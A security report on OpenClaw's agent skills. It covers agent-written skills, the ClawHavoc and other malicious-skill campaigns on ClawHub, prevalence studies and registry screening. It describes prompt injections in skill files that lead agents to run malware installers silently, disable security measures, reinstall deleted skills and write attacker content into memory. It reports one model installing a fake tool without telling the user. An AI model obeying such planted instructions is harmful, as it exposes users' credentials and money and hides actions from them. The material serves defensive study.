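RADAAR's tools do little work on the user's machine, because the plugin forwards every call to the company's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to use tools provided by a separate program, which may run on the same computer or on a computer owned by another company. When someone else owns the server, they can change how a tool works without changing anything on the user's machine.

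The three are often used together. In Anthropic's announcement of the open standard, Lisa Chapello of the automation company Zapier said that skills "encode repeatable procedures and best practices", while Zapier's MCP tools carry them out. OpenClaw's browser plugin includes a skill that explains how to complete tasks involving several web pages. Plugin skills have the lowest priority, so a workspace skill with the same name would replace those instructions but leave the plugin's tools in place.

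### Skills that agents write

OpenClaw's agents can also write their own skills through a feature called Skill Workshop. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* described the feature as experimental and disabled by default. In June, according to OpenClaw's *Skills config*, agents still had to wait for the operator's approval before applying a change. A blog post from that time, *Skill Workshop*, explained that this was because a skill is more than Markdown and "changes future behavior."

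OpenClaw's August release, *v2026.8.1*, turned on automatic learning by default for new installations, while existing ones kept their earlier setting, according to its release notes. By November, changes took effect immediately, and OpenClaw saved the previous version so that the user could undo them.

OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes how the agent learns skills from conversations. After ten rounds of the model's loop in a conversation, OpenClaw waits for a quiet moment and starts a background review. The model is given the conversation again and told to look for lessons worth keeping, such as a correction from the user or a method that worked after several failures. It can use only the tool for editing learned skills, and it can make at most one change. For example, if the user had to explain that Grandma's email provider rejects large attachments, the agent might save a procedure for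 checking the total size before sending.

The current documentation, also titled *Skill Workshop*, describes several safeguards. OpenClaw keeps the ten most recent versions of each learned skill. A scanner blocks changes with critical problems, such as a password in the text. Agents in a sandbox don't get the editing tool, and the tool can't alter skills that the user wrote or downloaded. But the per-agent lists don't apply to learned skills, so even an agent with an empty list can acquire new instructions this way.

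Undo also helps only if somebody notices the change. By default, OpenClaw shows notices of background changes in its browser app but not in the messaging app, so a person who uses the assistant only through Telegram won't see them. Operators who want to approve changes first can switch to a mode in which background reviews save drafts.

These limits apply to the editing tool. An agent with ordinary file access could presumably rewrite a SKILL.md in its own workspace directly, and OpenClaw would load the new text on the next turn.

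## How malicious skills attack their users

Attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub within days of OpenClaw becoming popular. According to *ClawHavoc*, a February 2026 report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the first was a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, which appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 more. They needed only a GitHub account at least a week old to publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News.

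On 1 February, the security company Koi published *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The report is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used for the work, though Yomtov checked every finding. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

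To profit from a skill, an attacker has to get people to notice and install it, get something harmful to run, and then collect data or money. Some attackers also keep access to the machine. The skills differ most in how they get the harmful part to run. An attacker can persuade the user to run a command, write instructions that the agent carries out itself, or have the skill fetch the harmful part after installation, so that a check at upload can't detect it. Many skills combine these methods.

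### Getting noticed and installed

Koi counted 29 skills with names such as `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`, which someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line program. Most of the campaign's skills were instead presented as tools on popular subjects, with 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube and 28 that offered to keep the user's software up to date. Many were copies of one another with a few random characters added to the name. Someone looking for a YouTube video summariser could find the same malware under more than two dozen names.

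Antiy found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, all from 12 accounts, two of which had published 1,067. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, examined the busiest account, hightower6eu. Its report *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) said that all 314 of the account's skills analysed by then were malicious. Three days later, Antiy attributed 677 malicious packages to the same account.

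Publishing in bulk also helps an attacker keep operating when skills are removed. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a fake `clawhub` skill that had 7,743 downloads when it disappeared from the registry on 3 February. Later that day, Snyk found that the attacker had returned with a skill called `clawdhub1`.

Download counts were easy to fake. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* reported that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had pushed a test skill's count past 4,000 by repeatedly requesting the same download. ClawHub later limited repeated downloads, but in March 2026 researchers at the security company Silverfort found a way around the limits. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that the registry's developers had left an internal function for raising the count open to the public, without the checks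 applied to ordinary downloads.

Silverfort's researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. It contained a small function, presented as routine telemetry, that sent them the user's name and the computer's network name. They then faked more than 20,000 downloads on the registry, which put the skill first in its category. Over six days, it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. The number of users may be lower, since one installation can run a skill many times, but they were real users who didn't know they were part of a test.

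The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs, citing the skill's high score. ClawHub calculates that score partly from downloads, so the fake count misled the agent much as it misled people. The maintainers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

Other attackers copy popular skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (November 2026) summarised an investigation by the company AIR Security into "improved" copies of such skills for coding agents. The copies can behave just like the originals while installing malware, so users have little reason to inspect them.

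### Persuading the user to run a command

Most ClawHavoc skills contained almost no code. Their SKILL.md files had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions for installing a helper program that the skill supposedly needed, but which was actually the malware. An attacker could do the same with the `photo-shrink` example from the previous section by adding one line to claim that the script needs a "photo engine" from some web page.

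Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) follows one such attack from the user's side. The user asks the agent to check Gmail, and the agent offers to install a Google skill from ClawHub. Once the user agrees, the agent reads the skill's instructions, reports that it needs a utility called `openclaw-core`, and passes on the link. No such utility exists, but the user has no obvious reason to refuse and runs the installer.

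A request to run a program is more convincing when it comes from the agent, because the user trusts the agent and is in the middle of a task they want done. Having the user run the program also gets the attacker around a sandbox because, as Snyk points out, limits on the agent's commands don't affect programs the user runs.

The steps differed by operating system. Windows users downloaded a ZIP archive from GitHub and opened it with a password printed in the instructions. The password kept scanners from looking inside the archive. Mac users had to visit a text-sharing site, copy a command and paste it into the Terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking web address, but most of the command was in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters. The decoded command downloaded a short script from the attacker's server. The script then downloaded the malware, removed the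 labels that macOS attaches to downloaded files, and started the program.

This arrangement kept the skill itself clean. VirusTotal examined a "Yahoo Finance" skill from hightower6eu that none of its antivirus engines flagged, since the file held little more than instructions. VirusTotal described the workflow itself as the malware.

Antiy says the malicious skills came with 500 to 700 lines of documentation, probably AI-written, with the dangerous step hidden in the setup section. It argues that engineers may be more likely than beginners to fall victim, because they often install helper programs and know how to use a terminal, while a beginner might not be able to follow the instructions. Antiy offers no figures for this, but early OpenClaw users did tend to be technical.

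### Leaving it to the agent

An agent with shell access can often run the installation command itself. Trend Micro, another security company, tested this in February 2026 with one of 39 skills that spread the same Mac malware, most of them already on Koi's list. OpenClaw recognised the trick and stopped when it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its model. When it used OpenAI's older GPT-4o, it either installed the fake tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Trend Micro doesn't give the number of trials, so the result is better treated as a demonstration than as a measure of either model's safety.

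When the agent ran the command, this malware still needed the user's help. It displayed a fake system message asking for the Mac's password, then requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users may have already granted that permission. macOS's security check had also rejected the program, so a victim had to get past several warnings.

Skills with their own scripts need less cooperation. Two of the six skills that Koi found outside the main campaign offered a working search of Polymarket's betting markets. In the middle of the search function, around line 180 of the script, the attacker had added one line that contacted a server and ran whatever it sent back. When Koi checked, the server's reply opened a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The line ran when the agent did an ordinary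 search, not at installation, so a reviewer who looked only at the setup steps would have missed it.

Another of the six, `rankaj`, was presented as a skill for fetching the weather. According to Antiy, it did fetch the weather, but it also read the file where OpenClaw stored its API keys and sent the contents to a web address.

An attack can also use only the agent's normal tools. *ClawdPwned*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, lists 49 likely malicious skills, including one that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. That skill is hard to judge from a summary because any shopping skill needs a way to pay. `wake-up-skill`, also described in the paper, is more clearly malicious because it writes content chosen by the attacker into the agent's memory.

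In June, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two skills that made money without stealing any data. One of them, `money-radar`, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links on that list. Older referral schemes swap the link when someone is about to buy something. With `money-radar`, the agent also recommended the product, so the user received what looked like impartial advice from their own assistant.

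The other skill, `letssendit`, told agents to send cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet to help launch a new token. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the token at the lowest price, then give some to the agents, and then launch it to the public. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand, which would let the operator sell at a profit. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme but reports no amounts.

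### Why attackers combine text and code

In a technical report for Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The scanner detected prompt injection in only 2.6% of all skills on ClawHub.

Their explanation is that the text and the code solve different problems for the attacker. Code can copy a folder of passwords and send it away, but something has to start it, and a cautious model may refuse. Text can make the code seem acceptable. Suppose a hostile version of `photo-shrink` includes a script that uploads the user's documents. A model that reads the script may notice the upload and warn the user. If the attacker writes in SKILL.md that the script makes a routine backup and that users find questions about it annoying, the model is more likely to run it without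 warning the user.

The pairing also makes detection harder, because antivirus programs look for harmful code and don't check whether English text is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that text alone can be enough, since it can persuade an agent with shell access to do what malware does. People with no programming skill could then write what the researchers call "natural language malware". Some of the skills they found told the agent to turn off security measures, with no apparent benefit to the skills' writers.

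The 91% figure depends on Snyk's definition of prompt injection, which covers any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose. It may therefore include fake prerequisites meant to fool the user as well as text meant to take over the agent. The researchers also counted copies under different names separately, and one party had produced more than 40 skills on the same pattern. The figure shows that the combination was common in early 2026, but it may reflect the habits of only a few attackers.

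### Getting past inspection

An attacker who keeps the harmful part of a skill on a server can change it at any time. The ClawHavoc skills, for example, linked to text-sharing pages outside the registry, which the attacker could edit without changing the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 21% of the confirmed malicious skills loaded content or instructions from outside at run time, compared with 2.9% of all skills on ClawHub.

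Honest skills can also download new instructions after they are installed. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had its users' agents check every few hours for a new version of its skill and download it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who don't accuse Moltbook of an attack, point out that whoever controls the website could send new instructions to all of its 1.5 million users' agents, and that reviewing the original file wouldn't reveal what those instructions will be.

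Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills*, from April 2026, describes a more elaborate case that had passed ClawHub's checks. The skill was supposed to recover the state of a distributed computer system. Its script downloaded data, decoded it in whatever order the server specified, and loaded it with a Python feature that can run code hidden in the data. Each step has legitimate uses, and the script contained no harmful command. The server was offline, so Tencent had to imitate it to show that the attack worked. The script was named `poc.py`, which programmers often use for a proof of concept, so this may have been another researcher's test.

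Attackers can also wait until a skill has gained users before making it malicious. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, found a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's skill registry, in which attackers copied real skills and left them harmless while installations grew, so inspecting an early version would have revealed nothing wrong. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers later added instructions telling agents to look for login keys and cloud and database credentials.

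Some skills got through screening with much less effort. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five harmful skills on ClawHub that the registry's automatic screening had not blocked. Two of these, `money-radar` and `letssendit`, contained no conventional malware. Another, `omnicogg`, had its malicious command at the start of a README file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had exposed `omnicogg` in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

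The last two were presented as assistants for TradingView, a website for stock and currency charts. They had the same false prerequisite, text-sharing page and encoded command as the skills Koi had described more than three months earlier. The attackers had changed the server and the password-stealing program, but not the wording pattern. One of the two still had a "Pass" from the registry in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

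### What attackers take

The Mac malware in ClawHavoc was a version of Atomic Stealer, or AMOS, which criminals rent on Telegram for 500 to 1,000 US dollars a month. Trend Micro found that it collects the following:

- the Mac's username and password, and the passwords, certificates and private keys in Apple's keychain
- saved passwords, cookies and credit cards from 19 browsers
- files from 150 cryptocurrency wallets and 17 desktop wallet programs
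- Telegram and Discord messages, and Apple Notes
- documents, spreadsheets and PDFs from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, along with KeePass password databases

The program packs the files and credentials into a ZIP archive and uploads it. Stolen cookies can be as useful as passwords, because a website may accept a copied cookie as proof that someone has already logged in.

Little of this is specific to AI agents. Criminals had earlier spread the same malware through pirated Mac software, and the version Trend Micro studied ignored `.env` files, where people often keep the API keys for their models. `rankaj`, however, targeted that file. The Windows malware recorded keystrokes, and Unit 42 describes a separate group of skills that sent cryptocurrency keys to the attacker through Telegram.

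Nobody has established how many people ClawHavoc harmed or how much they lost. Tencent states that the campaign had 247,693 confirmed installations and that attackers stole $2.3 million in cryptocurrency, but it cites no source for either number. Neither appears in the reports from Koi, VirusTotal, Trend Micro or Antiy. The firmest figure is much smaller and comes from Antiy, which found 60 malicious packages from one account still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. Even this is an uncertain count of victims, because the download counter is easy to inflate, as O'Reilly had shown, and many downloaders may never have run the fake prerequisite.

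Later install totals also don't measure the number of victims. Zenity (2026) reported that one malicious skill had passed 250,000 installs over several months before anyone detected it. The Next Web reported 1.7 million installs for one family of skills on skills.sh, but that figure is total downloads, and Zenity itself warned against reading it as a number of victims.

### Staying on the machine

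The version of AMOS that Trend Micro studied had no mechanism for running again after a restart, but one run was enough to copy the passwords. Deleting the skill afterwards doesn't undo the theft, so the user still has to change every password and move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet.

Other attackers want lasting access. Unit 42 says that some early "auto-updater" skills also created a scheduled job on the computer that kept contacting the attacker's server after the user removed the skill. The name suited the attack because users expect an updater to run on a schedule.

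Malicious skills can also persist through the agent itself, without a hidden program. Zenity found a skill that contained directions for the agent to edit its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another skill uninstalled Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and replaced it without notifying the user. An antivirus scan could miss both changes because they consist of ordinary text in files that the agent is supposed to read.

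The fake coding skills that AIR Security investigated use more traditional methods. They include a genuine, digitally signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, which loads a malicious file that the attacker placed beside it. That file sets Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain folders and then installs a trojan, which four scheduled tasks keep running. AIR advises victims to wipe the infected computer and change all their credentials from a different computer.

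According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker in this campaign also spread the malware by using a stolen GitHub login to add it to 20 legitimate projects by one developer, including one with 3,300 stars. The attacker's original account is gone, but on 26 November AIR still counted 487 public repositories carrying the malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where its page showed passes from three separate security audits.

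## How common dangerous skills are

Published estimates of the share of dangerous skills range from 0.16% to 91%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some counted *malicious* skills, whose authors built them to harm users. Others counted *vulnerable* skills, whose authors meant no harm but left flaws that an attacker could exploit. The highest estimates come from counting *flagged* skills, which set off a scanner but may be neither malicious nor vulnerable.

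Studies of large collections from 2026 found that roughly 0.1% to 1% of listed skills were malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 among about 150,000, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, confirmed 627 among 66,157. The share was much higher on ClawHub for a short time at the start of February, when the 341 malicious skills that Koi found made up 12% of the registry.

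The share of skills that are vulnerable depends on how serious a flaw must be to count. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, confirmed one dangerous type of coding flaw in 0.65% of ClawHub's skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, put the share at 26.1%, using a definition that included careless habits. Scanners flag even more skills. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), NVIDIA's SkillSpector reported a finding of low risk or higher for 91.4% of the ClawHub skills it checked, while Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard did so for 55.2%, so at least one of these rates doesn't measure how many skills are dangerous.

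| Source | Date of data | Skills examined | Method | What was counted | Result | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Code patterns and language-model classifiers | Malice, carelessness or risky patterns | 26.1% | None for each skill |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 from the same two registries | Pattern search, then a sandbox run | Malicious skills | 157 (0.16%) | Test run and two reviewers |
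| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Audit with an AI agent | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) | A person |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3 February 2026 | 3,984 from ClawHub's history | Language models and fixed rules | Any security issue | 36.8% | None for each skill |
| Same scan | Same | Same | Same | A critical issue | 13.4% | None for each skill |
| Same scan | Same | Same | Review of some flagged skills | Malicious skills | 76 (1.9%) | A person |
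| *MalSkills* | By March 2026 | About 150,000 from seven registries | Fixed rules and a language model | Malicious skills | 400 (0.27%) | A person |
| Li and colleagues | March 2026 | 48,682 on ClawHub | Tracing input through code | A path from the agent's input to running a command or code | 315 (0.65%) | A person, plus test runs of a sample |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | Joint analysis of text and code | Malicious skills | 627 (0.95%) | A person, aided by test runs |
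| *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* | By November 2026 | 84,560 on ClawHub | SkillSpector's results | Any finding rated low or above | 91.4% | None |

### Where the 36% comes from

The 36% figure comes from a Snyk technical report, in which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one security issue in 1,467 of 3,984 skills (36.8%). Many of these issues are things an honest skill needs to do. The scanner flagged 17.7% of ClawHub's skills for reading content from outside sources such as public web pages, and 8.7% for having direct access to money. It would flag a skill that summarises the news, because someone could plant instructions in an article.

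Snyk (2026) announced its results under the headline "Snyk Finds Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads". According to the text below the headline, 36.82% of skills had some security flaw, 2.6% contained prompt injection, and 76 were confirmed malicious. The headline therefore overstates prompt injection by a factor of about 14 and malicious skills by a factor of about 19.

The announcement also wrongly puts the share of ClawHub skills containing passwords or keys at 10.9%. The technical report puts it at 0.7%. Snyk's later paper, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), also gives 0.7% and leaves out the 36% headline figure. The 10.9% may have been copied by mistake from the figure for suspicious downloads, which is the same.

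The 76 confirmed cases are a minimum, because the researchers didn't have time to review every flagged skill. They make up 1.9% of the skills scanned, and eight were still available when Snyk published its findings.

Some sources credit other figures to the wrong organisation. The web article *From Magic to Malware* attributes the finding that 26% of some 31,000 skills had vulnerabilities to Cisco, but it comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who are mostly university researchers. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco for the claim that ClawHavoc planted more than 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". The count is close to the 824 that Koi reported, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills at the time, so the share was under 8%.

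### From 26% to 0.16%

The 26.1% and 0.16% estimates come from the same two registries, about a month apart, and several researchers worked on both. The estimates therefore differ mostly because of differences in definition and method.

Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 8,126 of 31,132 skills (26.1%). In their validation sample, 86.7% of the skills their scanner flagged had a real problem, and the scanner caught 82.5% of the skills that had one. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 7,045 of the flagged skills had a real problem (8,126 × 0.867). Including the ones the scanner missed, the total is about 8,540 skills (7,045 ÷ 0.825), or 27.4%. The false alarms and missed skills nearly cancel out, so scanner mistakes don't explain the high figure.

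The researchers defined "vulnerability" to include malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, and they say their method can't reliably tell these apart. Their lowest tier includes failing to specify which version of another software package a skill needs. They also found that 5.2% of skills had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but the later study shows that such patterns are weak evidence.

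For that study, Liu, Chen and colleagues began with a similar pattern search, which picked out 4,287 of 98,380 skills. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it tried to do. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, for example by sending the fake keys to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the 98,380 skills, or about one in 630. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools for sensitive work, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

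This figure is also a minimum. The researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the whole group would contain about 78 missed attacks, which would raise the share to 0.24%. A further 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test, which the researchers don't count as attacks. Even if all such candidates were malicious, the share would be just over 4%, far below 26%. The method could also miss malicious skills that matched none of the patterns, since the researchers never ran those.

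### How many flaws an attacker can reach

Li and colleagues looked only for unintended flaws. They could check the *dependencies* (the outside software packages a skill relies on) of at most 3,188 of the 48,682 skills, because most skills don't list them in a usable form. About half of the skills they could check used a package version with a publicly known flaw, but input from the agent could reach the flawed part of the package in only 3.0% of those skills. For example, a travel skill might rely on a package with a flaw in its image reader but never open an image.

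Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but easier to exploit. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by the agent could end up running as a command or as code. They tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. The two reviewers agreed less often on these cases than on the other types, so the count of 315 depends partly on judgement.

They then tested 200 flagged skills with a live agent, planting an attacker's instructions in material the agent had to process. The agent ran the attacker's command with 48.5% of the skills. In nearly all of these cases, the agent's own shell ran the command before the skill had even started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself only 5.0% of the time. Fixing every skill would have prevented few of these attacks, so the 48.5% mainly reflects how the agent builds its commands.

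### Copies, deletions and dates

Two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Without those accounts, 75 malicious skills remain among 65,605, and the share falls from 0.95% to 0.11%. One attacker made 54.1% of the 157 skills in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues. The higher figures describe what was in the registries, but they are a poor measure of how many people were attacking them, because a single uploader with a script can raise the rate severalfold.

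*MalSkillBench* (2026) found that attacks were also concentrated in one method. Of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 607 used a fake prerequisite, as most ClawHavoc skills did.

Researchers also differ in how they count copies. Liu, Wang and colleagues merged files with identical content, while Snyk's researchers counted renamed copies separately. Zhao and colleagues attribute 354 malicious skills to the account hightower6eu, VirusTotal attributes 314, and Antiy attributes 677. Antiy's total may include repeated or deleted uploads.

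Deleted skills can raise or lower an estimate. Liu, Wang and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they had collected, because the code was no longer online. They note that malicious skills were probably more likely to disappear, which would make their estimate too low. Snyk scanned a historical copy of ClawHub that included deleted skills, so its rate is higher than a user would have found on the site that day. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed as malicious could still be found on ClawHub, all 23 labelled malicious or suspicious. The follow-up didn't look for new malicious skills, so ClawHub may have had more than 23 in July.

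ClawHub also grew quickly, from 2,857 skills on 1 February to 67,453 on 31 May, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in the first half of February, but their share of the registry fell from 12% to under 8%. Converting a total to a rate, such as the roughly 900 malicious skills reported by the security company Bitdefender, therefore requires the registry's size on the same date. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) gives Antiy's February total of 1,184 alongside a registry of more than 60,000 skills. Those figures give a rate of about 2%, but 1,184 skills would have been 11% of the registry in mid-February.

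The share of skills that are malicious also varies by registry. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 0.19% of skills on skillsmp.com were malicious, compared with 0.08% on skills.rest. Neither site is ClawHub, and both mainly index skills from public code repositories. Developers use these skills with coding agents, so the rates may not apply to people who install skills for a personal assistant.

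### Reading the code around a skill

Instructions to read cloud passwords and restart servers are probably legitimate in a skill that belongs to a well-documented project for managing servers, but they look dangerous without that context. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such context changes whether a skill is judged dangerous.

Researchers collected 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. Scanner flags alone gave no stable estimate of the share that were suspicious, because the result depended on how many scanners had to agree. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%).

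The researchers then took the 8,153 pairs of a skill and its source code repository that both Cisco's scanner and their own analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 had rated as high risk. They drew 3,000 at random and were able to download the repositories for 2,887. For each pair, a language model read parts of the skill, the project's introduction and up to three code files. It judged whether the skill's purpose matched the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. About 72% of the skills matched their project's subject at least moderately well. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

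The 0.52% is the share of already flagged cases that still looked suspicious after one more automated check, not the share of all skills that are malicious. It leaves out ClawHub, where the largest known campaigns took place, because skills there have no linked GitHub repository to read.

The 15 cases are those where the skill fits its repository but the repository looks suspicious. The check could also miss an attacker who copies a genuine project and hides a few harmful lines in it, especially since the model read at most 100 lines of each code file. Two researchers manually reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. This supports the main finding, but the sample is so small that up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

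Even so, the study is good evidence that most high-risk flags on these skills are false alarms. It also suggests that reading the surrounding code, which cost less than one US cent per skill, could reduce them.

### The chance of installing one

All these rates weight every listing equally, but users don't choose skills at random. If they did, someone who installed 20 skills from the April snapshot by Zhao and colleagues would have had a 17% chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.9905²⁰), or about 2% if the two accounts that uploaded in bulk are excluded. The real risk could be much lower if users stick to well-known skills, or much higher if an attacker gets a malicious skill to the top of the search results.

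Some evidence suggests that popular skills are safer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. But scanners flag popular skills only slightly less often than skills overall. On the same registry, Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19% of all skills. eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* reports a higher rate from an audit of about 2,890 skills by the company ClawSecure. The audit also found "indicators" of ClawHavoc in 18.7% of those skills, which are warning signs rather than confirmed malware.

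Download counts are a poor guide to safety because attackers can fake them, as Silverfort showed. A skill can also become dangerous after many people have installed it. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listings that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. An attacker could have registered the repositories' names and uploaded new code under them. Scanning the existing files would not reveal this risk. Half of the affected skills on skills.sh had at most 25 downloads, but one had 2,032.

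Outside instructions create a similar problem on a larger scale. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 skills, about 12%, relied on instructions from untrusted outside sources. Those skills had been installed 6.7 million times in total. Most of their developers may be honest, but the popular sources carry the same risk as Moltbook's self-updating skill.

A single listing can also reach many people. In June 2026, the security company AIR said that a harmless fake skill it had built as a test had reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). In a registry the size of ClawHub at the time, one malicious skill would have raised the share of malicious listings by less than 0.002 percentage points.

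## How a registry checks and presents skills

ClawHub's operators decide whether a skill appears in search results, what warning it carries and how long it stays on the registry. In January 2026 they used little of that power, and anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish. By November, ClawHub hid every new release until it passed automated checks. This closes the easiest route for attackers, but the checks depend on scanners that often disagree with each other and with human reviewers.

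### From open uploads to a check before publication

After the first ClawHavoc reports, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on the registry. ClawHub packed a skill's files into a ZIP archive and computed a hash, a short code that identifies the archive. If VirusTotal already had an analysis for that hash, ClawHub used it. Otherwise it uploaded the whole archive, and Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that uses Google's Gemini model, read the skill and summarised what it did. ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight rated benign. It put a warning on suspicious ones but left them available, and it blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scans daily in case a benign skill later became malicious.

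OpenClaw conceded in its announcement that the scan was "not a silver bullet", since a skill that tells an agent in plain English to do something harmful contains no virus to recognise. The scan also ran after publication, so a new skill could apparently reach users before the result came back. In the same announcement, OpenClaw named Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher who had inflated the download count of his own test skill, as lead security adviser.

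OpenClaw next added ClawScan, which uses a language model to review the whole skill. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) records an early verdict from March, which rated a skill for auditing OpenClaw's own security as suspicious, with medium confidence. The skill had the agent download scripts from GitHub and run them, but its header mentioned neither the download nor the program needed for it. According to Unit 42, VirusTotal and ClawScan remained the main screening until May. Its researchers found five harmful skills that had got past both.

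In June, OpenClaw added NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector and announced that every skill would now pass a check before publication. But in its documentation from that month, OpenClaw wrote only that new releases "may" stay out of the install pages until review finished. Under the rule in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, as of late November, nobody can find, install or download a pending release, and ClawHub doesn't publish it if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

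### One skill's way through the checks

When the author of `photo-shrink` uploads it, ClawHub first checks that the author's login has permission to publish under the chosen owner name, then validates the skill's name, version and files. The author can add up to five topic labels, but ClawHub reserves 16 words that could be mistaken for an endorsement, including "verified", "trusted" and "official". The rule covers topic labels, so an author can presumably still write "trusted by thousands" in the description.

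Two outside scanners then examine the files. SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive capabilities and differences between a skill's stated and actual behavior. Tencent's A.I.G checks the instructions for known vulnerability patterns. Neither can block a skill on its own. ClawScan determines the verdict from their findings, the files, the header and any context from the publisher.

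According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main question is whether a skill's name, summary, requested authority and content match what users would reasonably expect. A photo skill that runs an image program easily meets those expectations. ClawScan might list the line "If the disk is nearly full, make room first" as a finding, because few people expect a resizing tool to delete other files.

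ClawScan reads a skill but doesn't run it, as ClawHub (2026) noted on an audit page from May. It can judge whether a link to an outside server belongs in the skill, but it can't predict what the server will send later.

ClawHub may ban what a scanner can't read. A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem. Refusing to publish skills whose scans time out should also make it harder to repeat the trick of `omnicogg`, which was too large for many scanners. These restrictions also affect honest authors. OpenClaw's engineers investigate timeouts using cases such as `fitatu-diary`, a single-file skill of under 8 kilobytes that had timed out in ClawHub's live system.

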